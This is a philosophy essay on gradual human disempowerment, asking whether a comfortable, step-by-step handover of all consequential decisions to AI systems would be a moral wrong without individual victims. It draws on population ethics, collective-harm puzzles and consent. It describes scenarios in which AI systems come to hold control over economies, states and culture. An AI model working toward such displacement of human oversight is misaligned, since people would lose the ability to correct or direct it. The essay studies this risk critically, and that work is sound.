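# Gradual human disempowerment as a moral harm without individual victims

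## What gradual disempowerment is and why it seems to harm no one

Gradual disempowerment is the stepwise loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* and contrasted it with the more familiar scenarios in which AI systems outwit their makers and take over abruptly. They consider it an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future, partly because they think it could leave people unable to feed themselves.

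Gradual disempowerment might also end comfortably. People could grow richer and more content from one generation to the next while losing control over the decisions that shape their world. They could even agree to stop having children and die out peacefully, the last of them in old age. It is easy to find such a future disturbing but hard to say what is wrong with it, because a moral complaint usually involves someone who has cause to complain, and here there may be no such person. Whether the loss would still be a moral wrong, and why, is a question more for moral philosophy than for forecasting, but answering it first requires a clear picture of the process.

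### How human influence could drain away

Economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want from them, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues call this fit "alignment", a word that AI researchers usually apply to machines. People maintain the fit partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting firms and choosing what to buy. Much of it needs no intention, because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. Anyone who wants a thriving economy or a strong state therefore has to keep large numbers of people alive, trained and reasonably willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

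The economy depends on people both as workers and as consumers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour has taken about 60 per cent for over a century. The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee, which a customer can buy because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages and the customer earns a wage too. Earlier machines such as looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to other work. An AI that did nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply would leave little other work to move on to. Wages would then stop being the main way households get money, and what households want would stop guiding what firms produce. This could happen without any firm intending it. A company that insists on close human supervision falls behind a rival that does not, and once employers and students expect a kind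 of job to vanish, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the job disappear sooner.

Governments depend on people in much the same way. A state that relies on taxes and citizen armies needs productive citizens and soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's historical argument that such needs drove states to become more inclusive. They contrast this with the "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue or similar rents and has less need to listen to its citizens. AI could put every state in a similar position by generating revenue without workers and by providing security forces that cannot refuse an order.

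Culture has had a cruder safeguard against destructive customs. Ideas and customs needed people to adopt them and pass them on, and communities that took up ruinous customs tended to lose out to their neighbours. Once AI systems write, select and pass on ideas themselves, an ideology could spread widely while ruining the people who live under it.

When one system makes up for the failures of another, people can become more dependent on the first. Suppose the state taxes the profits of AI companies and pays everybody an income. Households can then buy food, but the state gains economic leverage over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs, just as its own reasons to care about them are weakening. Meanwhile, economic power buys political influence, which protects economic power. Kulveit and colleagues add that all three systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that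 AI systems would probably pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

This argument rests on incentives, and most of its support comes from historical analogy. The best analogy is the rentier state, but it is imperfect because even an oil monarchy needs people to staff its police. No society has ever been able to do without human participation altogether, so there is no past case to check the prediction against.

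### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes of the process. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs, even though the economy is rich. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Because human customers have become a negligible market, suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm.

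In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. They might live on capital income, public redistribution or a universal basic income while labour's share of output falls towards zero and most economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. Public services could improve and crime could fall. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The paper compares the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists produce more ambitious work and reach wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

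Absolute disempowerment has clear victims, since people who cannot afford food or shelter are worse off than they would have been, which is a harm under almost any moral theory. It is harder to identify who is harmed by relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper named the process, say that it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never dropped below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. But they leave open who would bear this loss. They also write that the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and they expressly decline to discuss whether the systems they describe are ethical or just. Their paper therefore doesn't explain why the mildest form of disempowerment would be wrong.

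One answer is that comfort without influence is precarious. People who cannot steer the economy or the state have no way to defend their standard of living if conditions turn against them, and relative disempowerment may be a stage on the way to absolute disempowerment. This risk is a serious practical reason to avoid relative disempowerment, but the reason would lose its force if the comfort were secure. To find out whether the loss of influence is wrong in itself, one has to imagine a case without the risk.

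### When the loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic means of restoring it. The second condition excludes temporary losses of influence, which are less serious. Sienicki and Sienicki state that permanent disempowerment could coexist with biological survival and material prosperity, and that it need not begin with a disaster.

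Sienicki and Sienicki set a modest standard for "meaningful influence." People have it as long as they can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI systems operate. They need not supervise every machine or understand every piece of infrastructure. Heavy dependence on machines or a temporary delegation of authority is therefore not enough to count as disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe how people could become disempowered without noticing. Each transfer of a decision to a more capable system might be reasonable, but together the transfers could erode the institutions through which people could have reversed them.

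They distinguish the level of human agency at a given time, *H*(*t*), from the probability of avoiding its permanent loss, *Q*. They place *H* between 0 (none) and 1 (strong influence), a scale they acknowledge is only a convention. They define *Q* as P(not *E* | *F*), where *F* is some hazardous process and *E* is the permanent loss of meaningful agency. Neither a low *H* nor a low *Q* shows that we have passed the point of no return, because low agency might be temporary and the forecast might be wrong. *H* also doesn't measure how influence is spread among people, so a society in which a few hundred owners command the machines could get the same score as one in which every adult has an equal say.

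### Would it happen so quietly?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises gradual scenarios, above all those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, as technologically deterministic because they treat social change as a consequence of technical progress. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and no feedback loops slow the process down. Organised resistance hardly appears, although the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects a similar conflict on a larger scale between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Differences between American, European and Chinese institutions would also lead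 these regions to develop differently, whereas the gradual scenarios tend to assume the same decline everywhere. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a social upheaval that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. It could happen long before such AI arrives, and may redirect or stop its development.

The charge of neglect is somewhat too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and they answer that pressure from each system would weaken resistance in the others and that an AI-equipped state could forestall unrest. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that disempowerment might proceed gradually for a long time before any unrest broke out. Still, his objection makes a smooth handover seem less likely, and it has a moral implication that he does not develop. If people resist and the authorities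 crush them, the process has ordinary victims, so a handover can be victimless only if people go along with it.

Everyday use of AI gives some evidence that people willingly let it make judgements and decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each relevant transcript for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or take over the user's personal decisions and actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about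 8 per cent showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Users mostly asked for the AI's verdicts and ready-made messages, and in a separate sample of rated conversations they gave the flagged ones a thumbs-up more often than average. The flagged share of that sample also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. The study covers one product, examines each conversation in isolation, and measures potential harm far more than actual harm. It also does not measure lost influence over institutions. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he sees his situation accurately and acts on his own values, so a whole population could count as empowered while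 having no say in how its world is run.

### The test case

Real histories are too messy to show whether lost influence matters in itself, so it helps to imagine a simpler one that spans four generations. In the first, people still make most of the important decisions, but companies, ministries and households have begun to hand some of them to AI systems that decide better. They do so openly, by vote, contract and purchase, and nobody kills, threatens or deceives anyone. Later generations continue in the same way. By the fourth, no important decision depends on what any human thinks, and nobody has a realistic way to get the power back. The AI systems treat people well throughout and would go on doing so. In a second imagined history, people keep control and accept somewhat slower progress in exchange.

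| Generation | Felt welfare under handover | Felt welfare under retained control | Human influence under handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 90% |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 50% |
| 3 | 70 | 64 | 10% |
| 4 | 75 | 66 | 0% |

All these figures are stipulated rather than measured or predicted. "Felt welfare" means how well a life goes as the person living it experiences it, and every life in both histories is worth living. "Human influence" means the share of consequential decisions that people could still change. If the generations are the same size and everyone's score counts equally, total felt welfare is 270 under the handover and 252 under retained control. No generation experiences a worse life under the handover than its counterpart does under retained control, and by the fourth generation the handover is ahead by nine points.

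The scores measure only experience. Many philosophers think that a life can also go better or worse in ways the person living it never feels, for instance through achievement, knowledge of the truth or control over one's own affairs. So although the fourth generation in the table feels better off, it may not be better off overall.

The story has three variants, which differ in what becomes of the people.

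- **Variant A.** People live on in comfort without influence. They remain as capable of judgement as anyone today and could run things if they had the chance, but nothing of consequence turns on what they decide.
- **Variant B.** People choose, freely and without regret, to have no more children. The last of them die of old age after good lives, and there are no human beings after that.
- **Variant C.** People live on and enjoy their lives, but their capacity to judge and to take responsibility has withered. If the machines handed everything back tomorrow, nobody would know what to do with it.

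The variants separate losses that would probably occur together in an actual decline. In A, people lose only their influence. In B, humanity ends, and in C, the loss extends to what people are able to be. An argument against the end of humanity in B may not apply to A, where humanity continues, and someone who finds comfort without influence acceptable may still object to C.

The history is tidier than any real one could be. Its weakest point is probably consent, since the fourth generation grows up in a world that their grandparents gave up control of. Each generation agreed to the steps it took, but nothing in the story shows that anyone agreed, or could have agreed, on behalf of later generations.

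### Harming, wronging and badness

Some kinds of moral complaint apply less easily to the test case than others. To harm someone is to make them worse off or to put them in a bad state. Philosophers disagree over which description is right, and over much else about harm. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, accepts Ben Bradley's condition that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. This keeps the question of whether someone was harmed separate from the question of whether anyone did wrong.

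To wrong someone is to violate what one owes them, which can happen without harm. A stranger who enters a house while the owner is away, disturbs nothing and leaves unnoticed does the owner no harm, but he had no right to enter. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, uses a similar harmless trespass, taken from Ripstein, to challenge the hypothesis that an act wrongs a person because it goes against one of that person's interests. Harm can also occur without a wrong. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old one without wronging its owner. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, assume that people can harm others without wronging them, and distinguish wronging a particular person from acting impermissibly all things considered. That distinction matters for a handover because it leaves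 open whether an act could be wrong even though it wrongs no individual.

Badness is a property of outcomes, so an earthquake can be bad even though nobody did anything wrong, and one future can be worse than another regardless of who or what caused it. Philosophers dispute whether an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty with the test case now fits into three sentences, each of which has something going for it.

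1. The test case is morally objectionable: the outcome is bad, or people did wrong in bringing it about.
2. An outcome is morally objectionable only if it is worse for someone or wrongs someone.
3. The test case is worse for no one and wrongs no one.

These three claims can't all be true. If the handover is objectionable, and everything objectionable has a victim, then the handover has a victim, which contradicts the claim that it has none. Anyone who accepts two of the claims has to reject the third, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to reject.

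The idea that a wrong must have a victim is old. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to question it, phrased it as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a careful version, on which a choice is wrong, and makes one future worse than another, only if it harms someone who ever lives in that future, leaves them worse off or affects them badly in some other way. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so not every setback is a wrong. The version in the list above is even broader and so harder to reject, because it also counts people who are wronged without any setback to their interests. A strict person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some person, is narrower.

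Some philosophers would still insist that a wrong needs a victim and conclude that nothing is wrong with the test case. David Boonin takes this view of choices that determine which people will exist, provided their lives are worth living. His explanation for why the conclusion feels so wrong is that low well-being is normally a sign that someone has been made worse off, and people react the same way even when no one has been. A defender of the handover could likewise argue that people without power have mostly fared badly throughout history, so our alarm at a powerless fourth generation may be a sound habit misapplied to a case without the usual mistreatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Boonin that people who fully understand that a case is unusual often still judge the choice wrong. The same could be true here, though nobody can be very confident of that from reflection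 alone.

Others keep the objection but deny that the test case has no victims, whatever its felt-welfare scores. On theories of well-being that count more than experience, the fourth generation may be worse off than those scores suggest. Comparing it with the people who would have lived if humans had kept control is awkward, though, because a different history would have produced different people (the non-identity problem). Rights theorists can argue that one generation gave away what belonged to the next. Contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject on their own behalf, can ask what a member of the fourth generation might say against a principle that permits the handover. Philosophers who understand freedom as the absence of domination have perhaps the most direct reply. On their view, a person is unfree under any power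 that can interfere at will and that the person cannot check, even if it never interferes, so the machines' kindness would be irrelevant.

One can also drop the demand for a victim. People who locate wrongness in an agent's motives or character can do this, as can pluralists such as Larry Temkin, who rank outcomes partly by ideals like equality and human flourishing. So can anyone who thinks humanity has final value, that is, value for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Hans Jonas likewise held that people owe the preservation of humanity to an idea of what human beings are, rather than to any future individual. But if an outcome can be bad without being bad for anybody, it is harder to explain why there is no duty to keep adding happy people to the world. The simplest theory of this type also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better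 than a smaller one whose members flourish.

That theory is total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of well-being in them. A total utilitarian can object to an outcome that has no victim. If they count only felt welfare and leave aside any well-being the machines might have, they will welcome the comfortable loss of influence in variant A, because its total of 270 is higher than the 252 under retained control. They will deplore the childless loss of influence in variant B if the fourth generation is the last. The handover's total then stops at 270, while a single further generation under retained control, even at an unchanged 66, would bring that history's total to 318.

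## How many harmless-looking steps can add up to a wrong

The test case seems to lack a culprit as well as a victim, and these are separate puzzles. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong. Smoke from ten thousand chimneys can make a town ill even though no householder could have prevented any illness by putting out one fire. A ministry that passes its planning decisions to an AI system during the handover can truthfully say that human influence would have declined just as much without that one contract. Every other ministry, firm and household can say the same, and if the excuse is valid, nobody is to blame. Philosophers have argued for some forty years about whether it is valid, mostly using cases of pain, thirst and pollution, which clearly have victims.

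### A thousand torturers

Derek Parfit published the best-known of these cases, the Harmless Torturers, in 1984. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers had his own victim and turned the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim couldn't notice the difference made by any single turn, but together the turns caused severe pain. The torturers then changed their method, so that each pressed a button that turned the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffered exactly as before, yet no torturer made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

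The torturers plainly act wrongly, but it is hard to explain why by looking at a single button-press. Parfit saw two possible explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms, which add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. The other is that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, whatever his own press does.

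The appeal to the group is weaker than it looks. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that a torturer whose press changed nothing can ask why it should count among the acts that did the harm. Parfit also had doubts. He imagined a morning when only one torturer turns up, and natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as five hundred presses would. The torturer's press then has the same effect as the 501st press on an ordinary day, and Parfit could not see why it should matter whether other torturers or natural causes had produced the existing pain. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the appeal to joint effects altogether.

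Both explanations still imply that we can miss a very great wrong if we judge acts one at a time by their noticeable effects. Hans Jonas had drawn a similar lesson from technology, whose effects accumulate in ways he thought earlier ethicists had never had to consider.

### Must some act make a difference?

If no torturer makes a difference, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have the most trouble explaining why any of them acts wrongly. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism by arguing that somebody always does make a difference. His first example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer's purchase will probably change nothing, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, so its expected harm is the suffering of one factory-farmed bird. Whether a customer actually makes a difference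 depends on the day's total. If 50 customers buy one chicken each, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away, but if 67 do, no single customer could have prevented either order.

Suppose *n* people together cause a harm *B* for a total gain *g*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of setting off the harm. The expected value of one person's act is then (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm outweighs the gain.

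The chance that one act decides the outcome can be smaller than 1 in *n*. In Mark Budolfson's example, an election has 1,000 voters and a reliable forecast of who will win, so the chance that one vote decides the result is far below 1 in 1,000. Brian Hedden replies that a consequentialist can simply use the better estimate. This answers the objection to the theory, but it may leave only a very weak reason to act, for instance late in the handover, when people have already given up nine in ten consequential decisions.

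The torturers are harder for Kagan because none of them seems to have any chance of triggering a pain the victim can feel. He argues that such a case is impossible. In his version there is one victim and a thousand switches. With every switch off, the victim says he is in no pain. If one more switch never changed how he felt, he would have to give the same answer at one switch, at two, and so on up to a thousand. But at a thousand he is in agony and says so, so at least one switch must change how he feels. Kagan adds that the victim might miss the change when he compares neighbouring settings with each other and detect it only when he compares each with zero.

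Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan's argument is a version of the sorites paradox. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, and by the same reasoning there are no heaps. That reasoning must fail somewhere, but the paradox alone doesn't prove that a particular grain makes the heap. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, thinks that Nefsky's reply defeats Kagan's argument as stated without showing that his conclusion is false. The leading theories of vagueness do imply that some switch changes whether the sentence "he is in pain" is true, as Gunnemyr argues in *Making a vague difference* (2024). But that boundary might lie only in how the words apply, and Kagan's argument requires a change that the victim can feel.

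Zach Barnett has a better argument against dismissing tiny effects. He imagines ten thousand thirsty travellers on a staircase, one to a step. Each step has a canteen, with one drop in the first, two in the second, and so on to the top. The traveller at the bottom proposes that she go to the top while everyone else moves down a step. If losing a single drop can't make anybody's thirst worse, this greatly relieves hers and harms nobody. But after ten thousand such moves, the travellers would all be back where they started, and they would have to say that every move had reduced their suffering. It is much easier to believe that single drops matter. Gunnemyr finds this argument convincing, and it seems to need fewer doubtful assumptions than Kagan's proof.

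The dispute matters less for a handover than for the torturers, because influence isn't a feeling. Kagan himself allows that parts of well-being other than experience might come in amounts too small to perceive. In the test case, a contract that takes one consequential decision away from humans reduces human influence whether or not anyone notices. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post in reply to Nefsky, treats overfishing the same way. It may be vague whether a fish stock counts as healthy, but each fish taken leaves the stock slightly less able to recover.

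One reader of the post objected that small differences in some things don't matter. If two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, it is hardly unfair that one gets an extra drop. The same could be true of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki's modest standard of meaningful influence, for instance, allows a great deal of delegation. On such a view, most contracts in the handover take away nothing that matters, and there may be no exact point at which the losses begin to matter.

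Nefsky's own solution fits this possibility. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016) she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Voters seem to assume this about their own votes. The resulting duty is what Kant called an imperfect duty. A driver worried about the climate has to leave the car at home often enough, but not on any particular Sunday. Likewise, a ministry would have to leave enough decisions to humans over the years, and an inspector could not tell from one contract whether the ministry had done so.

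### A hundred firms

The torturers know what they are doing to their victims, whereas most delegation to AI would be ordinary business. Suppose that each of 100 firms can delegate its decisions to an AI system. Delegating earns a firm 5 and costs every firm, including itself, 0.1. The cost might arise because each delegation eliminates wages that customers would have spent, one of the economic pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

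If *k* other firms delegate, a firm that also delegates gets 5 − 0.1(*k* + 1), and a firm that doesn't gets −0.1*k*. Each firm is therefore better off by 4.9 if it delegates, however many others do.

| Firms that delegate | Result for each of them | Result for each holdout | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 | −250 |
| 99 | −4.9 | −9.9 | −495 |
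| 100 | −5 | – | −500 |

All 100 firms delegate and each ends at minus 5, although each would have stayed at zero if none had delegated. The process looks like a success at first, because firms that delegate stay above zero until the fiftieth joins them.

Each contract does measurable damage, so the example doesn't depend on imperceptible effects. The other 99 firms lose 9.9 in total and the firm that delegates gains a net 4.9, which a consequentialist who counts every firm equally can easily condemn. It is harder to blame the firm. The last holdout has a net loss of 9.9 while its rivals each lose 4.9, and its restraint spares each of them only 0.1. Its managers might sincerely wish that nobody had delegated and still see no sensible alternative to joining in. All 100 firms would benefit from a rule that bound them all, but no firm can make such a rule alone.

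### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for injustice that arises in this way, from many people's ordinary and mostly acceptable conduct. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she argues that obligations of justice come from the social processes that connect people, and so can hold between people who share no government. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), the anti-sweatshop movement inspired the theory because shoppers felt responsible for distant garment workers although they had done nothing morally wrong in buying clothes. Young thought the feeling was justified because everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a political responsibility, distinct from moral or legal guilt, to work with others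 to change it.

On this view, each of the 100 firms has to press for the common rule, whether or not anyone has proved that any of them did wrong. A firm can't escape this duty by saying "my contract made no difference," but having the duty doesn't make every purchasing manager comparable to a torturer.

It is less clear whether taking part is the right test. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that participation in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. It proposes instead that participants have some responsibility to put the process right unless they have an excuse, and that people who did not participate may have it too. This fits the firms better, because a small firm that would go bankrupt by holding out might have an excuse, and a government that had delegated nothing could still be the only body able to impose the rule.

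Christopher Kutz also separates accountability from fault. In an example that Nefsky discusses, two friends go on a picnic, and one ruins a flower bed with the blanket while the other is fetching the drinks from the car. The friend at the car did nothing wrong but still owes the gardener something, perhaps an apology, because the picnic was a joint project. Kutz recognises that some cases like that of competing firms involve no joint project, so his account can't simply be applied to them. Young's account can be applied to competing firms because it requires only that they all contribute to the same process.

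### Adding up needs something to add

The torturers' machines hurt people, sweatshops exploit garment workers, and each of the 100 firms loses 5. Somebody clearly loses in each of these cases, and the difficulty is tracing the loss to anyone's act. In the test case, it is not clear from the start that anyone loses.

Cumulative reasoning can explain how a wrong lacks a culprit but not how it lacks a victim, as changing one number in the example shows. Suppose each contract costs every firm 0.02 instead of 0.1. If all 100 firms delegate, each ends with 5 − 2 = 3, which is better than where it began. Suppose too that each contract puts one per cent of all consequential decisions permanently beyond human reach. After the hundredth contract, every firm has gained, but people no longer decide anything of consequence. The test case resembles this version, because the handover lowers nobody's felt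 welfare. Someone who thinks that the 100 contracts add up to a wrong has to say what they take away and from whom. If they take nothing from anyone, the number of contracts doesn't explain the wrong.

One objection to Barnett's staircase leaves room for a harm to a group without an individual victim. Erik Carlson, Magnus Jedenheim-Edling and Jens Johansson point out that his argument assumes that a group's total suffering stays the same if no member's suffering changes. Someone could deny this and say that the 9,999 travellers who each give up a drop suffer more as a group, although none of them suffers more individually. But this gives little support to a critic of the handover. The travellers together lose nearly a pint of water that they badly need, whereas nobody in the test case loses any comfort, so there is no hidden loss of felt welfare for the group to suffer.

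The same reasoning would apply fully if losing influence were itself a loss to the people who lose it. A 50th or a 5,000th contract could then wrong people by taking a small part of something they had reason to keep. But the claim that losing influence is itself a loss needs a separate argument about what influence is worth to a person whose life feels good without it.

### Consent to each step and consent to the result

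Defenders of the handover can point out that each contract had willing parties and each law had a majority, but it is doubtful that agreeing to each step amounts to agreeing to the result. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990) showed that this is doubtful even for one person acting alone.

A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Before each decision he can try all the settings. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so every week he seems to have a good reason to take the money. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

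The man knew all the facts, was under no pressure and consented to every step, but he would have refused the whole bargain if someone had offered it at the start. Each week he agreed only that the next setting with another $10,000 was better than the present one without it. He never preferred setting 1,000 to setting 0. The generations in the test case choose in much the same way. The third generation compares a little less influence with the 50 per cent it inherited. Nobody asks it to compare 10 per cent with the 90 per cent its grandparents had.

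It is hard to say what the self-torturer did wrong. The usual answer is that he should have planned a stopping point and kept to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a man who never made a plan hasn't broken one, although he has clearly made the same mistake. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the irrationality lies in the whole pattern of choices. The man wants a life reasonably free of pain, a vague goal that he can defeat without making any single irrational choice. White considers this incomplete too, and proposes that we judge the man's choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted one.

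On either of the last two views, people could go badly wrong through steps that each looked sensible. But both views judge one man's choices by his own aims. Thousands of firms and four generations don't share one set of aims, and a firm that agrees to its own contract hasn't agreed to everybody else's. We can also tell that the self-torturer has made a mistake because he regrets it and would pay to undo it, whereas the fourth generation may be entirely content. In variant C, its members can no longer judge such things, so their contentment would be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

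The first generation could consent to the result itself by voting on the entire history, with all the figures in front of them. That would remove the objection about piecemeal choice, but not the one about later generations. Individual choices don't amount to consent to the result, even when everybody knowingly makes the same one. In a talk, Parfit imagined that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children, and that everyone chooses it. Each person knows they are giving up having children, but nobody decides that there will be no next generation. The childless ending in variant B comes about in a similar way.

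However, a lack of consent does not prove a wrong. Nobody agreed to the centuries of small shifts in speech that turned Latin into other languages, and those shifts wronged no one. Consent matters most when it permits something that would otherwise violate a person's claim, so a critic still has to identify that claim.

### Whether a loss needs a moment

Humanity can lose control without losing it on any particular day. A defender of the gradual handover might reply that, since there was no such day, perhaps humanity never lost control. This is the sorites paradox again, and the same reasoning implies that nobody has ever gone bald and that the self-torturer is as comfortable at 1,000 as he was at 0. The philosopher Peter Unger accepted conclusions of this kind and denied that there are any heaps at all, but few people will want to go that far to defend the handover. In the test case, influence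 falls from 90 per cent to nothing, which is a large change wherever one draws the line between having control and lacking it. Whether the change is bad depends on what influence is worth, not on the number of steps.

The missing boundary makes the loss harder to prevent. Nobody can name the contract that people should have refused, and any proposed stopping point will look arbitrary and may have to be. White grants that fixing a plan in advance is sound practical advice for the self-torturer, even though it doesn't explain his error, and suggests that he might do no better than to pick a setting more or less at random from an acceptable range. He has to pick it early because he can't turn the dial back.

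## Whether anyone is made worse off

In the test case, people in the fourth generation have no influence, but they enjoy their lives more than anyone before them did. Whether the handover leaves anybody worse off depends on whom we compare these people with and on what makes a life go well.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Person-affecting views can be narrow or wide. Narrow views hold that one outcome is worse than another only if some particular person is worse off in it. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, notes that on such a principle the existence of more people could not be in itself better, even if their lives were worth living. If people lived for a thousand years but had no children, as he imagined, human history would end, but on this principle the outcome would be no worse.

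On the wide form, we benefit people by giving them good lives, even though they would not have been worse off if they had never existed. Late in life, Parfit took one principle of this kind seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. In variant A, where people live on in comfort without influence, the handover is better in both ways. In the childless variant B, the two conflict. If retained control leads to a fifth generation at 66, it has a higher total than the handover (318 against 270) but a lower average per generation (63.6 against 67.5). Parfit did not say how to weigh the two, and he regarded the principle as only one of our beliefs about such cases.

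Jan Narveson summed up the narrow view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Most of us think this way about parenthood: when a couple decide not to have a child, we don't think the child has missed out. If the same holds for whole generations, the absence of a fifth generation in variant B is no loss.

This intuition is hard to turn into a consistent principle. In *The Value of a Person*, John Broome tried out what he called the constituency principle. It applies to two states of affairs that contain the same people, except that one also contains an extra person with a good life. The principle ranks the two states by how well things go for the people they share, ignoring the extra person. This leads to a contradiction when there are three states. In the first, Ann has a wellbeing of 60 and no children. In the second and third, her wellbeing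 is still 60, but she has a son, Ben, whose wellbeing is 40 in the second and 60 in the third. By the principle, the second and third states are each exactly as good as the first, so they should be equally good. But the third is plainly better than the second, because it is better for Ben.

Someone could instead say that Ben's existence makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, so we can't rank a state with him against a state without him. Broome objects that this sort of neutrality is "greedy", because adding Ben can keep a loss to Ann from making the world worse. Suppose that Ann drops to 59 and Ben has 60. That is better than Ann at 60 with Ben at 40, which was not worse than Ann alone at 60. So it can't be worse than Ann alone at 60 either, even though Ann has lost a point and Ben's existence should count for nothing. According to *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*,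 from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, Broome suggested in a talk that this probably gives us reason to reject the intuition. We would then have to put a value on every change in population that a policy causes.

If neutrality is greedy, a critic can't use the missing fifth generation to show that the handover in variant B is worse, and a defender may not be able to use the earlier generations' greater enjoyment to show that it is better.

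### Different histories, different people

Who comes into existence depends on small differences in when people conceive. Parfit (1984) argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* that if your parents had conceived at a different time, their child would have been somebody else. Large policies therefore change who will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* mentions a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not otherwise have existed.

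Parfit illustrated the consequences with a choice between depleting and conserving natural resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But under conservation, different couples would have met and had different children, so the people who live in the bad times would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made them worse off. The narrow view therefore implies that nothing is wrong with depletion, which most philosophers find very hard to accept.

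The handover changes who exists in the same way. Everyone in the first generation is already alive when it begins, so they exist in both histories, and their felt welfare is 60 in each. A few of the oldest members of the second generation also exist in both, because they were conceived before the first contracts affected anyone's daily life. Their felt welfare is 65 instead of 62. The rest of that generation would not have existed without the handover, since under retained control their parents would have held other jobs, married other people or conceived children at different times. By the third generation, almost nobody exists in both histories.

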